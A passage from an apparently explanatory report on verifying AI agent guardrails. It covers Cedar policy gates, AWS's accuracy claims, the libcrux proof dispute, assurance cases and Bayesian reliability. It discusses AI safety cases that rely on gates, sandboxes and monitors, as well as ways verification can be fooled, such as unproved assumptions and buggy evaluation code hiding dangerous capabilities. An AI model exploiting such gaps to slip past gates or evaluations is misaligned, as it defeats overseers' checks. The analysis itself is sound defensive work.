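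The policies also work badly together. Five of the seven are "permit" rules for trades, and a request is allowed if it matches any permit rule and no "forbid" rule applies. If a bank installed all seven, a $30,000 trade without the required approval would go through as long as the agent had looked up a price in the last 30 seconds. Writing the limits as "forbid" rules, as AWS does in its article on authoring, avoids this.

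Dogwood's validator would reject the sixth policy, which has an extra closing bracket. It would accept the seventh, as long as the tools it names exist, because a reversed rule is still well formed. AWS acknowledges that validation "doesn't confirm that the policy says what its author meant".

### What "up to 99%" accuracy measures

AWS's Automated Reasoning checks examine what a language model writes rather than the tools it calls. A company might use them to check its chatbot's answers about refund rules. In *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), AWS promises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses from LLMs" and "provable assurance". It repeats the 99% figure in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026). Two days later, in *Prove It, Part 1*, Buliani, Chunawala and colleagues (2026) told startups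 to offer users "mathematical certainty, not just probabilistic assurance".

An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, explain how the service works:

1. Before anyone uses it, a language model translates the company's policy document into logical rules. Experts can review and correct them.
2. When the chatbot gives an answer, several language models (three in the main experiment) independently translate it into premises and a conclusion.
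3. If the translations agree, an SMT solver determines whether the rules and the premises force the conclusion to be true. Only then is the verdict "valid".

Their example shows what the solver adds. A park charges $50, or $37.50 in the low season. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee, and tax adds 10%. A senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough in the low season, and the chatbot answers no. The obvious calculation agrees:

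($37.50 × 0.60 + $10) × 1.10 = $35.75

But visitors may also pay up to half the fee with credits, which cost $0.60 for each dollar of value, though the discount then falls to 25%. The fee before tax is now $38.125. The visitor covers $15 of it with credits that cost $9 and pays the other $23.125 in cash:

($23.125 + $9) × 1.10 = $35.34

The senior can get in, so the chatbot's answer doesn't follow from the rules. The solver found this case, but two Claude models had accepted the answer when asked to judge it.

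If the translations are right, such a verdict is as reliable as the solver. To measure the whole service, including the translations, An and colleagues ran it on 1,689 statements, of which 1,131 were valid and 558 were not. They report a "soundness" of 99.4%, which they define as

1 − (wrong "valid" verdicts / all decisions) = 1 − 10 / 1,689

In logic, a checker is sound only if it never wrongly approves a statement, so one that wrongly approved ten is not sound. If soundness is instead measured as a percentage, a checker that never approves anything scores 100%. If 99.5% of a chatbot's answers were correct, a checker that approved all of them would score 99.5%. Readers therefore need the other results to judge the service.

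| | Automated Reasoning checks | The same with one translation | Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid statements approved, of 1,131 | 169 | 317 | 622 |
| Other statements wrongly approved, of 558 | 10 | 27 | 49 |
| Soundness | 99.4% | 98.4% | 97.1% |
| Share of approvals that were right | 94.4% | 92.2% | 92.7% |

The service's accuracy in the usual sense, the share of all verdicts that were right, was about 42%. Soundness is the only measure in the paper on which the service reaches 99%, so the advertised "accuracy" most likely refers to soundness. If so, "detecting correct responses" is a poor description, because the service recognized only 15% of the valid statements.

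The service made wrong approvals rare, as its designers wanted, with 10 compared with the language model's 49. But it did this mainly by approving fewer statements. Its approvals were wrong 5.6% of the time, compared with 7.3% for the language model, and a difference that small could be chance. A company that acts on the service's "valid" verdicts can expect about one in eighteen to be wrong on statements like these, which is far from mathematical certainty.

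AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* describes two more limits. A "valid" verdict covers only what the policy's variables can express. The service might approve "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note" if no variable records whether the note is genuine. The service also reports its findings without acting on them, so the customer's own code has to block a bad answer.

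### AI-written policies that pass a verifier

When a language model writes the policy, people can review it once and leave it unchanged, which is easier than checking a new translation for every answer. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) present a pipeline that turns an agent's instructions, tool descriptions and policy documents into what they call "formally verified policies" in Cedar.

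A language model writes the policies, and two critics check them. The first is ordinary software that checks the syntax and schema and looks for contradictions and rules that have no effect. The second is a language model that assesses whether the policies match the original text. Only the first critic's checks are formal, and they do not cover what the text means. "Formally verified" here means little more than that the policies are well formed and do not contradict one another, which is what AWS's two-stage check establishes.

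Mondl and colleagues replayed recorded runs of the medical records agent that Hong and colleagues had tested, and counted how many runs Mondl and colleagues' own policies would have blocked. In one set of ordinary tasks, recorded with Hong and colleagues' guardrails active, the policies would have blocked 167 of 300 runs. They would have blocked 85 of the 86 runs in which the agent tried to change a record.

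The researchers interpret this as better coverage because, by their count, Hong and colleagues had written guardrails for only 23 of the 88 rules. But they did not measure how much useful work the policies prevented. A policy that refused every change would have blocked all 86 runs and scored higher. The two rules that fired most often require the agent to restate the patient and to get confirmation before a change. Either the agents broke these rules in nearly every run or the policies are stricter than the rules, and the formal checks don't show which. Mondl and colleagues also warn that developers may switch off protections that are too restrictive.

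*AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) gives the solver a description of the policy's intended meaning to check against. The system first builds a target from floors, which are requests the policy must allow, and ceilings, which limit what it may allow. In the paper's example, a musician shares an album through an app. The floors require the policy to let band members and the producer download tracks that are not under embargo, and the ceiling bars everyone else from downloading anything. A language model drafts the small pieces that the system uses to compute this target, and a reviewer approves each piece. Another model call then writes the policy, and the solver checks it against the target and returns any counterexample.

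Passing this check means much more, but the reviewer can still approve a bad target. Suppose the drafted vocabulary gives each user a role, and the rule lets anyone with the role "band member" download the album. Members of every other band could then download it too. Later checks cannot reveal this error, the researchers note, because they all use the same vocabulary.

In 200 cases with an independently prepared correct policy, AutoCedar produced an equivalent policy 89.0% of the time, compared with 66.0% when the same model wrote the policy directly. In a different test, where the researchers supplied the target, AutoCedar satisfied it in all 221 tasks. The difference between 100% and 89% roughly indicates how often a policy can pass verification without matching what people meant. AutoCedar's reviewer may be another language model, and a buyer should find out whether it was.

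### The dispute over libcrux

Libcrux is Cryspen's cryptographic library in Rust. It implements ML-KEM and ML-DSA, new standards for key exchange and digital signatures that should withstand quantum computers. Kobeissi reports thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library, hpke-rs.

Nine of the bugs were in code without proofs. One of them, a byte-order mistake, caused real decryption failures in the post-quantum part of the Signal messenger's protocol. Another was a missing check that the X25519 standard requires. A third let an integer overflow, so the program reused a number that must never repeat. Two more made ML-DSA signature verification violate the standard.

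The other four were in the specifications and proofs. For ML-KEM, Kobeissi found a wrong constant, a missing mathematical step and a false proof about converting data to bytes. For ML-DSA, the specification defined multiplication wrongly, and proofs about code for certain Intel processors relied on that definition as an axiom.

A wrong specification should worry users even if the program computes the right results, because no valid proof can show that correct code matches a wrong specification. Either the code contains the same mistake, the proof is flawed, or nobody proved that part of the code against the specification.

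Kobeissi sorts the failures into five types and finds the same five in libcrypto, AWS's verified cryptographic library, so a careful project can evidently have them too. The projects differed in how systematically they documented the failures, whether they reran the proofs automatically when the code changed, and how clearly they told users what the proofs cover. Kobeissi calls the gap between claims and reality "verification theatre".

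Cryspen's Karthikeyan Bhargavan described the company's methods in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026), published a week after Kobeissi first submitted the paper. Bhargavan agrees with much of the criticism. He acknowledges that not all of libcrux is verified, that the guarantees cover only the verified modules, and that users also have to trust the compiler, the system libraries and the verification tools. Cryspen was revising its documentation to make this clearer.

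Bhargavan's main evidence is the record of HACL\*, an older verified library that Firefox and Linux use. Its 245,000 lines of verified source code produce 135,000 lines of C and assembly, and the compiler adds 1,800 lines of unverified C. In nine years, the developers twice found mistakes in the specifications. More often, users found bugs in the small unverified part, such as in code that handles byte order. This fits the pattern in CompCert and lean-zip and supports the claim that the proofs removed most bugs from the code they cover.

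The two sides disagree on two matters of fact. Bhargavan wrote that nobody had found a bug in libcrux's verified code, but that was before the revision in which Kobeissi counted at least four bugs inside the boundary. The disagreement may also depend on whether a wrong specification counts as a bug in the code. Bhargavan also states that every change to Cryspen's projects must pass verification again. *The Verification Facade*, a post from Kobeissi's firm, Symbolic Software, alleges that the build system by default accepts everything without checking the proofs. A prospective user with the source code could settle this second dispute by inserting a false claim and running the build.

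The post accompanied a second paper, Kobeissi (2026), in *Verification Facade*, which criticizes Cryspen's toolchain, hax. Hax translates Rust programs in 35 steps into F\*, the language in which Cryspen proves its theorems. Kobeissi describes three kinds of gap between the program and the translation:

- The translation can change the meaning. For example, the F\* version treats an integer overflow as a crash, while Rust programs built for release normally continue with a wrong number.
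- The translation can leave an operation undefined. F\* knows that rotating the bits of a number gives another number, but not which one. The ChaCha20 cipher rotates by 16, 12, 8 and 7 bits, and a version that used 15, 11, 7 and 6 would pass the same proofs.
- A developer can insert an assumption that nobody proves. In one demonstration, a programming mistake sets a bit that should be clear, and the next line tells F\* to assume that the bit is clear. From this contradiction, F\* can "prove" anything about the rest of the function.

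Kobeissi wrote five small programs to demonstrate these gaps, and three passed full verification. The programs are not part of libcrux, so they don't show that Cryspen's code contains such mistakes. Ordinary tests would catch the weakened cipher, since its output would not match the published examples. The demonstration with the false assumption is more troubling, because its signatures still verify and only a test of that particular bit would fail. Kobeissi also confirmed that hax works as claimed for simpler code, such as loops with a fixed number of rounds, and told its developers about the problems before publication.

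Bhargavan's account appeared about two months before this second paper, so it is not a response to it, but it already lists hax among the things that need careful review and testing. Both sides therefore agree that this translator is part of the trusted computing base. They still disagree about whether people who read "formally verified" would know that.

### Questions for a buyer

1. *What does the theorem state, and about which code?* For AgentCore, the answer is a model of Cedar in Lean. A vendor should be able to point to the statement, and the buyer should set aside several days for an engineer to understand it.
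2. *What connects the proved version with the one that runs?* Cedar relies on random comparison and libcrux on a translator. The buyer should ask when the comparison last found a difference, or who has tested the translator.
3. *Which facts in a request come from the language model?* In AWS's discount example, the agent itself reports the product types.
4. *Can a caller avoid the component or reset its memory?* With Dogwood, an engineer can test this in minutes by starting a new session and by sending a request without a session ID.
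5. *Who compared the rules with what the company wants?* One request that each rule should allow and one that it should refuse would have exposed the reversed rule in AWS's banking example.
6. *What is the percentage a percentage of?* For Automated Reasoning checks, the useful numbers are the 10 wrong approvals out of 179 and the 962 valid statements that the service did not confirm.
7. *Which judgments did a language model make?* In the pipeline of Mondl and colleagues, a model alone decided whether the policies match the source text.
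8. *Do the proofs run again after every change, and what do they assume?* The libcrux dispute turns partly on this. The vendor should supply a list of all unproved assumptions, and the build should fail when someone adds a false theorem.

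## How an assurance case uses test results and proofs

A buyer who gets good answers to all eight questions still has to decide whether together they justify trusting the product. Engineers in the nuclear and aerospace industries have long had the same problem, because each test report, analysis or review supports only part of the conclusion they need. An assurance case sets out how all this evidence together supports the conclusion. If the conclusion is that a system is safe, engineers usually call the assurance case a safety case.

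### The parts of a case

The top claim is the statement that somebody wants to rely on, such as "The shop gives away at most $500 a day in refunds requested by its agent." The context specifies which version of the gate, which payment provider and which definition of a day the claim covers. Argument steps divide the top claim into smaller claims and give the reasons these support it. Evidence, such as a test report or a checked proof, supports the smallest claims. A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, a step or a piece of evidence.

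*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. It stresses that engineers should start a safety case when development starts and maintain it until they retire the system.

Engineers usually draw an assurance case as a tree, in one of two notations. Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE) has one type of box for claims, one for arguments and one for evidence. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) uses the terms "goals" for claims and "strategies" for arguments, and its arrows mean either "supported by" or "in context of". Engineers can draw the same case in either notation.

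### Steps without gaps

In many assurance cases, the smaller claims only make the larger one likely. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) proposed a stricter method, in which each step should be deductive where possible, so that the smaller claims guarantee the larger one. Engineers must mark and justify any gap that remains. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) explains that a gap could hide a safety flaw. If the smaller claims merely suggest the larger one, either the reasoning is wrong or a claim is missing.

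The missing claim is often a side-claim, which states the condition under which the step works. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) gives the example of an electrician who has installed a light. The light is OK if the bulb, switch and wiring are OK, with the side-claim that nothing else matters. A sceptic objects to this side-claim because a light that works today may fail next week. The objection is correct, so the electrician has to revise the case, perhaps with evidence that the bulb is a long-lasting type.

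A finished assurance case is structured like a proof, but its premises are judgments about the world, so its conclusion can be no more certain than those judgments.

### What evidence measures and what people take it to show

Assurance 2.0 also separates a claim about "something measured" from a claim about "something useful". During the Second World War, the US Army Air Force counted bullet holes in returning aircraft to decide where to add armour. Because these planes had all survived, the count showed where a plane could take damage and still return. The fuselage had 1.73 holes per square foot and the engines 1.11, which seemed a reason to armour the fuselage, but the statistician Abraham Wald advised adding armour where there were no holes.

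Test results need the same care. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss a report that a system "passed *N* tests". Even an unreliable system would eventually pass *N* tests if nobody counted its failures, so the measured claim should be that it passed *N* in a row and had no other failures. In another example, engineers have checked a test oracle thoroughly, but against the previous version of the system. If the requirements have since changed, that evidence does not show whether the oracle is correct for the changed requirements.

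An assurance case also treats a proof as evidence. The measured claim is that a particular tool accepted the proof, and the useful claim is that the code satisfies its specification. The case doesn't repeat the proof, but it needs further claims about why people can trust the tool.

### Looking for reasons to doubt

*Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three kinds of defeater, which the refund gate can illustrate:

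- A rebutting defeater gives a reason to think a claim is false, such as accounts that show $600 in refunds on one day.
- An undermining defeater gives a reason to distrust the evidence, such as a test report from an older version of the gate.
- An undercutting defeater accepts the evidence but denies that the conclusion follows. For example, a valid proof may be about a definition that differs from the code.

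In Assurance 2.0, a case stays open while it contains an unresolved doubt. If the engineers find that the doubt is justified, they change the system or the case, or accept the problem as a residual risk and explain why it is tolerable. If they refute the doubt, they can keep it in the case with their answer so that later reviewers don't have to start again. The aim is an "indefeasible" case, in which no remaining doubt would change the decision.

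### A small case for the refund gate

Suppose the shop's engineers have written the gate in Rust and repaired the parser crash that fuzzing exposed. They have added a lock to the design but forgotten to put it in the code. Three other faults have also gone unnoticed: the test bypass is still there, the caller still treats a crash as approval, and the written rule still omits store credit.

The engineers divide the top claim into three:

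1. The written rule limits everything that the shop counts as a refund.
2. The gate never approves a set of refunds that breaks the written rule.
3. The shop pays a refund only if the gate has approved it.

The three claims do not yet guarantee the top claim. If the payment provider resends a request that timed out, the shop could pay an approved refund twice, and all three claims would still be true. The engineers therefore add to the third claim that the shop pays each approved refund only once, and the three claims then guarantee the top claim.

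The engineers have one result from each method. The table shows what each result measures, what the engineers want to conclude from it, and how they can investigate the most serious defeater.

| Result | What the engineers take it to show | Defeater | Further evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property-based testing: the gate agreed with a simple model on 300,000 random sequences of requests | The gate applies the rule correctly when requests arrive one at a time | The gate may treat an order number that the tests never tried differently | A bounded model check of the Rust code that leaves the order number open |
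| Fuzzing: the repaired parser ran for 24 hours without a crash | A malformed amount cannot lead to a payment | Another input may still crash the parser, and the caller may then pay | A test that crashes the gate on purpose and checks that the caller refuses |
| Model checking: the design kept to the limit with up to six simultaneous requests | Simultaneous requests cannot break the limit | The code may lack the lock | A simulation that runs the real code through different orderings |
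| Proof: Lean accepted the theorem that no list of requests takes the total over the limit | The gate keeps to the limit however many requests arrive | The Lean definition may differ from the Rust code | The same bounded model check |

All four defeaters turn out to be justified. The bounded check returns the special order number, which also shows that the Lean definition left out the bypass, so the engineers delete the bypass. The crash test shows the caller paying out, so they make the caller fail closed, and the case then depends much less on the fuzzing result. The simulation produces two checks followed by two records, so they add the lock.

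After these repairs, the bounded check and the proof support each other. The check can establish that when the total is within the limit, the Rust code never lets a single request take it over, whatever the order number and amount. The engineers can then restate the Lean theorem to cover any gate with this property. Its proof by induction extends the result from one request to lists of requests of any length, which the bounded check could not do. The theorem no longer needs a Lean copy of the gate that might differ from the real one.

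This argument needs two more claims. The first is that the gate handles one request at a time. The simulation is good evidence for this, but it is a proof only if it tries every ordering. The second is that the total survives a restart, which the engineers can test by making the storage fail while the gate is running.

None of the four results supports the first claim, that the written rule limits everything the shop counts as a refund. The shop's finance staff could check this claim by listing every way of returning value to a customer and comparing the list with the rule. They would find store credit on the list but not in the rule. The engineers would then have to change the rule and repeat most of the earlier work, because the property, the model and the theorem all state the old limit. The assurance case helps by making the first claim explicit, so that someone has to produce evidence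 for it. A proof begins with the second claim, so it would not have required that evidence.

### Which tests a proof can replace in aviation

Aviation has rules for using proofs as evidence. DO-178C, the certification standard for aircraft software, dates from late 2011 and has a supplement on formal methods called DO-333. *Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy, Ledinot et al., 2013) describes the supplement. A manufacturer has to show that the executable program meets its requirements for both normal and abnormal inputs, and DO-333 allows formal verification to replace tests for either.

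Manufacturers that rely on tests must also measure which parts of the code the tests run, in order to find missing tests, inadequate requirements and code that serves no requirement. A proof doesn't run the code, so DO-333 replaces this measurement with four other checks:

- The proofs cover each requirement completely, and the engineers have justified every assumption.
- The requirements define the correct output for all input conditions.
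- No output depends on an input that it should not depend on.
- The program contains no code without a corresponding requirement. Engineers have to check this by review or by an analysis that is not formal.

The last check would point a reviewer to the refund gate's bypass. The second would not reveal the missing store credit, and Moy and Ledinot acknowledge that formal methods cannot detect missing requirements in general.

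If the proof is about source code, the manufacturer must also show that the proved properties hold for the compiled program. It can examine the code the compiler produces or the compiler itself, though examining the compiler is rare because of the effort. Airbus analyses the compiled code, including the effects of the compiler's settings. A proof about the compiled program avoids this step, but the Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Formal Methods Objectives for Executable Object Code* (2020) explains that the manufacturer still has to meet the usual objectives for that program, plus one for the formal work.

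An assurance case that uses a proof also needs evidence for the proof tool. DO-178C doesn't allow unsound tools, and a companion standard, DO-330, sets out how to qualify a tool. NASA's *DO 330 case studies KT* describes a project that examined what could make formal tools unsound and simulated the qualification of two of them.

Airbus has used proofs instead of unit tests for parts of the critical software on the A380, the A350 and the A400M military transport. An engineer writes the requirements of each function as logical conditions, and a tool tries to prove that the C code meets them. Moy and Ledinot report that this takes less effort overall than unit testing, even with extra checks, mainly because the proofs are easy to repeat after a change. Their paper gives no figures, and several of its authors work for companies that use or sell such tools. Airbus still tests how the parts work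 together, including their timing and their interaction with the hardware. According to *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (2011), a presentation of the draft supplement, some testing is always necessary.

The supplement has seen limited use. An article in Military Embedded Systems calls the lack of agreement on how to apply it a major obstacle.

### What the highest security certificates require

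Common Criteria (2022) is an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products. It has seven assurance levels, and formal models are compulsory from the sixth level up.

| | Level 6 | Level 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Formal work | A formal model of the security policy | Also a formal specification and a formal presentation of the high-level design |
| Developer's tests | Based on the specification and the design | Also based on the implementation |
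| Independent confirmation of those tests | A selection | All of them |
| Independent search for vulnerabilities | Against attackers with high potential | The same |

The top level is called "formally verified design and tested". The proof covers the design, and the developer has to map the whole implementation to that design, but the evidence about the running product comes largely from tests and attempted attacks. Higher levels therefore require more testing as well as more proof. In practice, the top level suits only products with a narrow security function, which a policy engine might well have.

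The formal requirements have recently become stricter. The standard's summary of both levels mentions a model of "select" security policies, but *Formal methods* (2025), a guidance note from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, explains that the 2022 edition requires the model to cover all of the product's security functions. A vendor can therefore no longer model only one convenient policy.

Certifying each part of a system does not certify the whole. If a certified gate runs on a certified operating system, the two certificates give no formal assurance about how the gate and the operating system interact. Common Criteria has separate packages for such combinations, but they cover only attackers with much lower attack potential than those considered at levels 6 and 7.

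### Safety cases for AI models

AI developers have begun to write safety cases for their most capable models, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include them in their safety policies. How much these cases depend on supporting software varies with the kind of argument they make. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds. An inability argument claims that the model cannot cause a given harm, a control argument claims that safeguards would prevent it, and a trustworthiness argument claims that the model would not cause it even though it could.

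Barrett and colleagues apply Assurance 2.0 to an inability argument about cyberattacks. One of its claims is that the model would not help attackers who use conventional methods "even absent safeguards", so a proof that a safeguard works would not support it. The claim depends on the code that runs and scores the tests of the model's abilities, because a bug there could make a dangerous model look harmless.

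A control argument, by contrast, relies heavily on the gates, sandboxes and monitors. The theorem about LeanGuard could support a claim that the gate blocks every forbidden call, if other evidence shows that every call goes through the gate and that the facts given to it are true.

Clear public examples of an AI safety case that rests on such a proof are hard to find. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) recommends research on proving that AI-written code, the software around a model and containment measures meet precise specifications. But it concludes that current methods cannot give strong assurance about how the most advanced systems behave. Developers who prove that a gate meets its specification therefore still have to argue most of a typical AI safety case.

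Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety engineering, find that many AI safety cases lack basic parts. One case cites evidence directly for the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel cyberattack", without explaining why the claim follows from what was measured. They also object that these cases concentrate on the decision to release a model and argue that it is safe because tests found nothing wrong. They point out that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions throughout development, and that a test flight without a crash is only part of the evidence. Proofs that engineers write while designing a gate would fit this approach better than a test campaign just before release.

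The word "proof" can lead readers to confuse what somebody measured with what they conclude from it. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) presents a system that gives users cryptographic proof that a specific open-source guardrail ran when an agent produced its response. This would expose a company that advertises a guardrail but doesn't run it. But the guardrail may be poor, and the researchers warn against advertising their system as "proof-of-safety".

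### Whether a case biases the people who write it

The main objection to safety cases is that they encourage confirmation bias. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher quoted in *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, expects them to have "bad epistemic effects" because researchers have to argue that a model is safe. Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* proposes that companies instead publish risk reports, which would collect the evidence about current and near-future risks without having to reach a favourable conclusion.

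Safety engineers know the problem well and use the term "paper safety" for a document that merely approves what the company has already decided. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case does what Greenblatt wants, because engineers collect evidence about risks throughout development and base the argument on it. On this view, the objection applies to badly made cases.

Bloomfield and Rushby accept that the danger is real and built Assurance 2.0 partly to counter it. They suggest recording defeaters and also having a second team write a countercase, which argues that the top claim is false. The second team's task is easier than the first's because one strong defeater is enough. For the refund gate, the second team would only have to find one way to get more than $500 out of the shop, and store credit would be an obvious thing to try. Barrett and colleagues add that some of the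 challengers should come from outside the company, because developers inevitably have blind spots about their own systems.

These are sensible precautions, but the argument for them is mostly theoretical. In 2020, Bloomfield and Rushby wrote that the usefulness of countercases still had to be evaluated in practice. The search for defeaters also depends heavily on who does it. In *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, Gohar and Hunter (2025) note that this search is usually unstructured and offer seven broad categories of defeaters as a starting point.

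A list of defeaters can also be biased. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns of "confidence-inflating" defeaters, which make a case look more thorough than it is. The refund gate's engineers could write down the risk of a bug in Lean's kernel, refute it with two independent checkers, and never ask what the shop means by a refund. To make such bias easier to detect, *Defeater Cards* recommends that engineers record why they included each defeater, how serious it would be and, if they dismissed it, why. A reviewer can then check the reasons for each dismissal, but still has to think of the doubts that nobody wrote down.

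## How to weigh and combine the evidence

After dealing with the defeaters in their case, the engineers have to decide how much confidence the proof about the refund gate and the record of passed tests justify together. Bertolino and Strigini describe two extreme positions on such evidence. People who take the "statistical" position accept a claim of reliability only if realistic testing or operation supports it, while "perfectionists" want convincing signs that the software has no defects. The two groups state their requirements differently, so nobody can compare their claims directly. Engineers can use Bayesian probability to combine both kinds of evidence in one calculation.

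### A failure rate and a probability of perfection

A test record supports a claim about a failure rate because it shows how often the program behaved correctly when it ran. A proof contains no such frequency, so nobody can deduce from a Lean theorem that the gate fails once in a million requests rather than once in a thousand. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014) argue in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* that analysis of a program's text should instead raise our confidence that the program has no faults at all, in which case its failure rate is zero.

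The probability of perfection is the degree of belief that a component has no fault that could violate a given claim. In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) prefer "perfection" to "correctness" because engineers judge correctness against detailed requirements, which may be wrong. For the refund gate, perfection means the shop never gives away more than $500 a day, regardless of the gate's specification.

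A valid proof therefore doesn't make the probability of perfection 1. The step from the Lean theorem to the shop's goal needed four premises, about the specification, the definition, the compiler and runtime, and the environment. Suppose the engineers think these have a 5%, 2%, 1% and 3% chance of being false. The chance that at least one is false is at most the sum, 11%, whether or not the premises are independent, so the probability of perfection is at least 89%. Adding a doubt of one in 100,000 about Lean's kernel would barely change that figure.

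Let θ be the probability of perfection and *q* the failure rate if the component is imperfect. The chance that it handles *n* independent requests without a failure is

θ + (1 − θ)(1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>

Only the second term shrinks as *n* grows. *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (Strigini and Povyakalo, 2013) gives the example of a system that must act 10,000 times in its life. To be 90% sure that it never fails, an assessor could show that its failure rate is at most about one in 100,000. A 90% probability of perfection gives at least the same assurance, even if the system must act a billion times.

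### Adding test results to a proof

A perfect gate is certain to pass *n* tests, and an imperfect one passes them all with probability (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a gate that has passed them all is imperfect is

(1 − θ)(1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup> / (θ + (1 − θ)(1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>)

Multiplying this by *q* gives the expected failure rate, which is the chance that the gate decides the next request wrongly:

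(1 − θ)*q*(1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup> / (θ + (1 − θ)(1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>)

The engineers don't know *q*, but they can look for the value that gives the worst result. The table shows three values for θ = 0.5 and *n* = 10,000.

| Failure rate *q* if the gate is imperfect | Chance that an imperfect gate passes all 10,000 tests | Expected failure rate after the tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.005% | 4.5 × 10<sup>−8</sup> |
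| 1 in 7,800 | 28% | 2.8 × 10<sup>−5</sup> |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99% | 5.0 × 10<sup>−7</sup> |

The tests would almost certainly have exposed a high failure rate, and a very low one does little harm. With θ = 0.5, the worst case is a failure rate in between, about 1 in 7,800, which gives an expected failure rate of 2.8 × 10<sup>−5</sup>. With θ = 0.9, the worst-case expected failure rate is 3.9 × 10<sup>−6</sup>, about seven times lower. The engineers would need about 71,000 tests to get that low with θ = 0.5. When θ is 0.9 or more, the worst-case expected failure rate is close to 0.37(1 − θ)/*n*, so halving the doubt about perfection, 1 − θ, lowers it about as much as doubling the number of tests, *n*.

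If the shop's agent requests 100 refunds a day, 2.8 × 10<sup>−5</sup> amounts to about one wrong decision a year, and 3.9 × 10<sup>−6</sup> to about one every seven years. Both figures are averages over the engineers' beliefs. In the worst case for θ = 0.5, there is a 78% chance that the gate never errs and a 22% chance that it errs between four and five times a year.

Researchers call this approach conservative Bayesian inference. An early paper on it is *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011). In ordinary Bayesian inference, an assessor has to say how likely every possible failure rate is, and few people could justify such a detailed answer. Strigini and Povyakalo proved that the prediction is worst when all the remaining doubt is placed on a single, suitably chosen *q*, so the assessor needs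 to supply only θ.

However, each question has its own worst case, so Strigini and Povyakalo warn against taking any other figure from the calculation, such as the 78% above. If *q* is close to zero, passing 10,000 tests is almost no evidence that the gate is perfect, so a cautious estimate of the probability that it is perfect stays at 50%.

The formula also needs the same conditions as the 3/*N* bound: realistic inputs, independent tests and a sound oracle. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) finds that assuming independence can make the results extremely optimistic, and shows how assessors can account for their doubts about independence. Salako and Muhammad (2025) extend the method in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, deriving the worst case over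 collections of such problems.

### Why doubt dominates the early risk

Sometimes the claim is a very low failure rate rather than perfection. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, suppose that assessors are 99% confident in a failure rate of at most 10<sup>−9</sup> and sure that it is no worse than 10<sup>−3</sup>. The chance of an accident at the next use is then at most

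0.99 × 10<sup>−9</sup> + 0.01 × 10<sup>−3</sup> ≈ 10<sup>−5</sup>

This is 10,000 times the claimed rate, and almost all of it comes from the 1% chance that the claim is wrong. Claiming a lower rate of 10<sup>−12</sup> with the same confidence would barely change the result.

Operation without failures gradually reduces the doubt. If θ, the prior probability that the software is perfect, is 0.5, then after a year without failures the chance of another failure-free year is at least 83%, provided use stays the same. If θ is 0.9, the chance is at least 97%. An assessor who gave perfection no weight and considered every failure rate equally likely would put the chance at only about 50%.

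### A reliable channel and a possibly perfect one

At the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain, either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody thought they could plausibly claim it was faultless. Instead, it had to fail at most once in 1,000 demands (occasions when it has to act). The secondary system is hard-wired and far simpler, so a claim that it is faultless might be credible. Littlewood and Rushby worked out how reliable such a pair can be.

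An AI agent can have a similar arrangement, with a language model that reviews each payment and a refund gate made of simple code, either of which can refuse. Let *p*<sub>A</sub> be the probability that the reviewing model wrongly approves a forbidden payment, and *p*<sub>B</sub> the probability that the gate is imperfect. The argument has four steps:

1. A forbidden payment goes through only if the model and the gate both approve it.
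2. A perfect gate never approves one, so the gate must be imperfect.
3. In the worst case, an imperfect gate approves every forbidden payment that the model approves.
4. Whether the gate contains a fault is a fixed fact about the gate. It doesn't make the model any more or less likely to err on this particular payment.

The chance that a forbidden payment goes through is therefore at most *p*<sub>A</sub> × *p*<sub>B</sub>. If the model misses 1% of forbidden payments and the engineers put the chance that the gate is imperfect at 5%, the bound is

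0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005, or one in 2,000

This is again an average over two possibilities: either the gate is perfect and no forbidden payment gets through, or it is imperfect and up to one in 100 may.

If both components sometimes fail, multiplying their failure rates would not be valid, because a payment that causes one to fail may also be more likely to cause the other to fail. Step 4 avoids this problem because perfection concerns all inputs at once.

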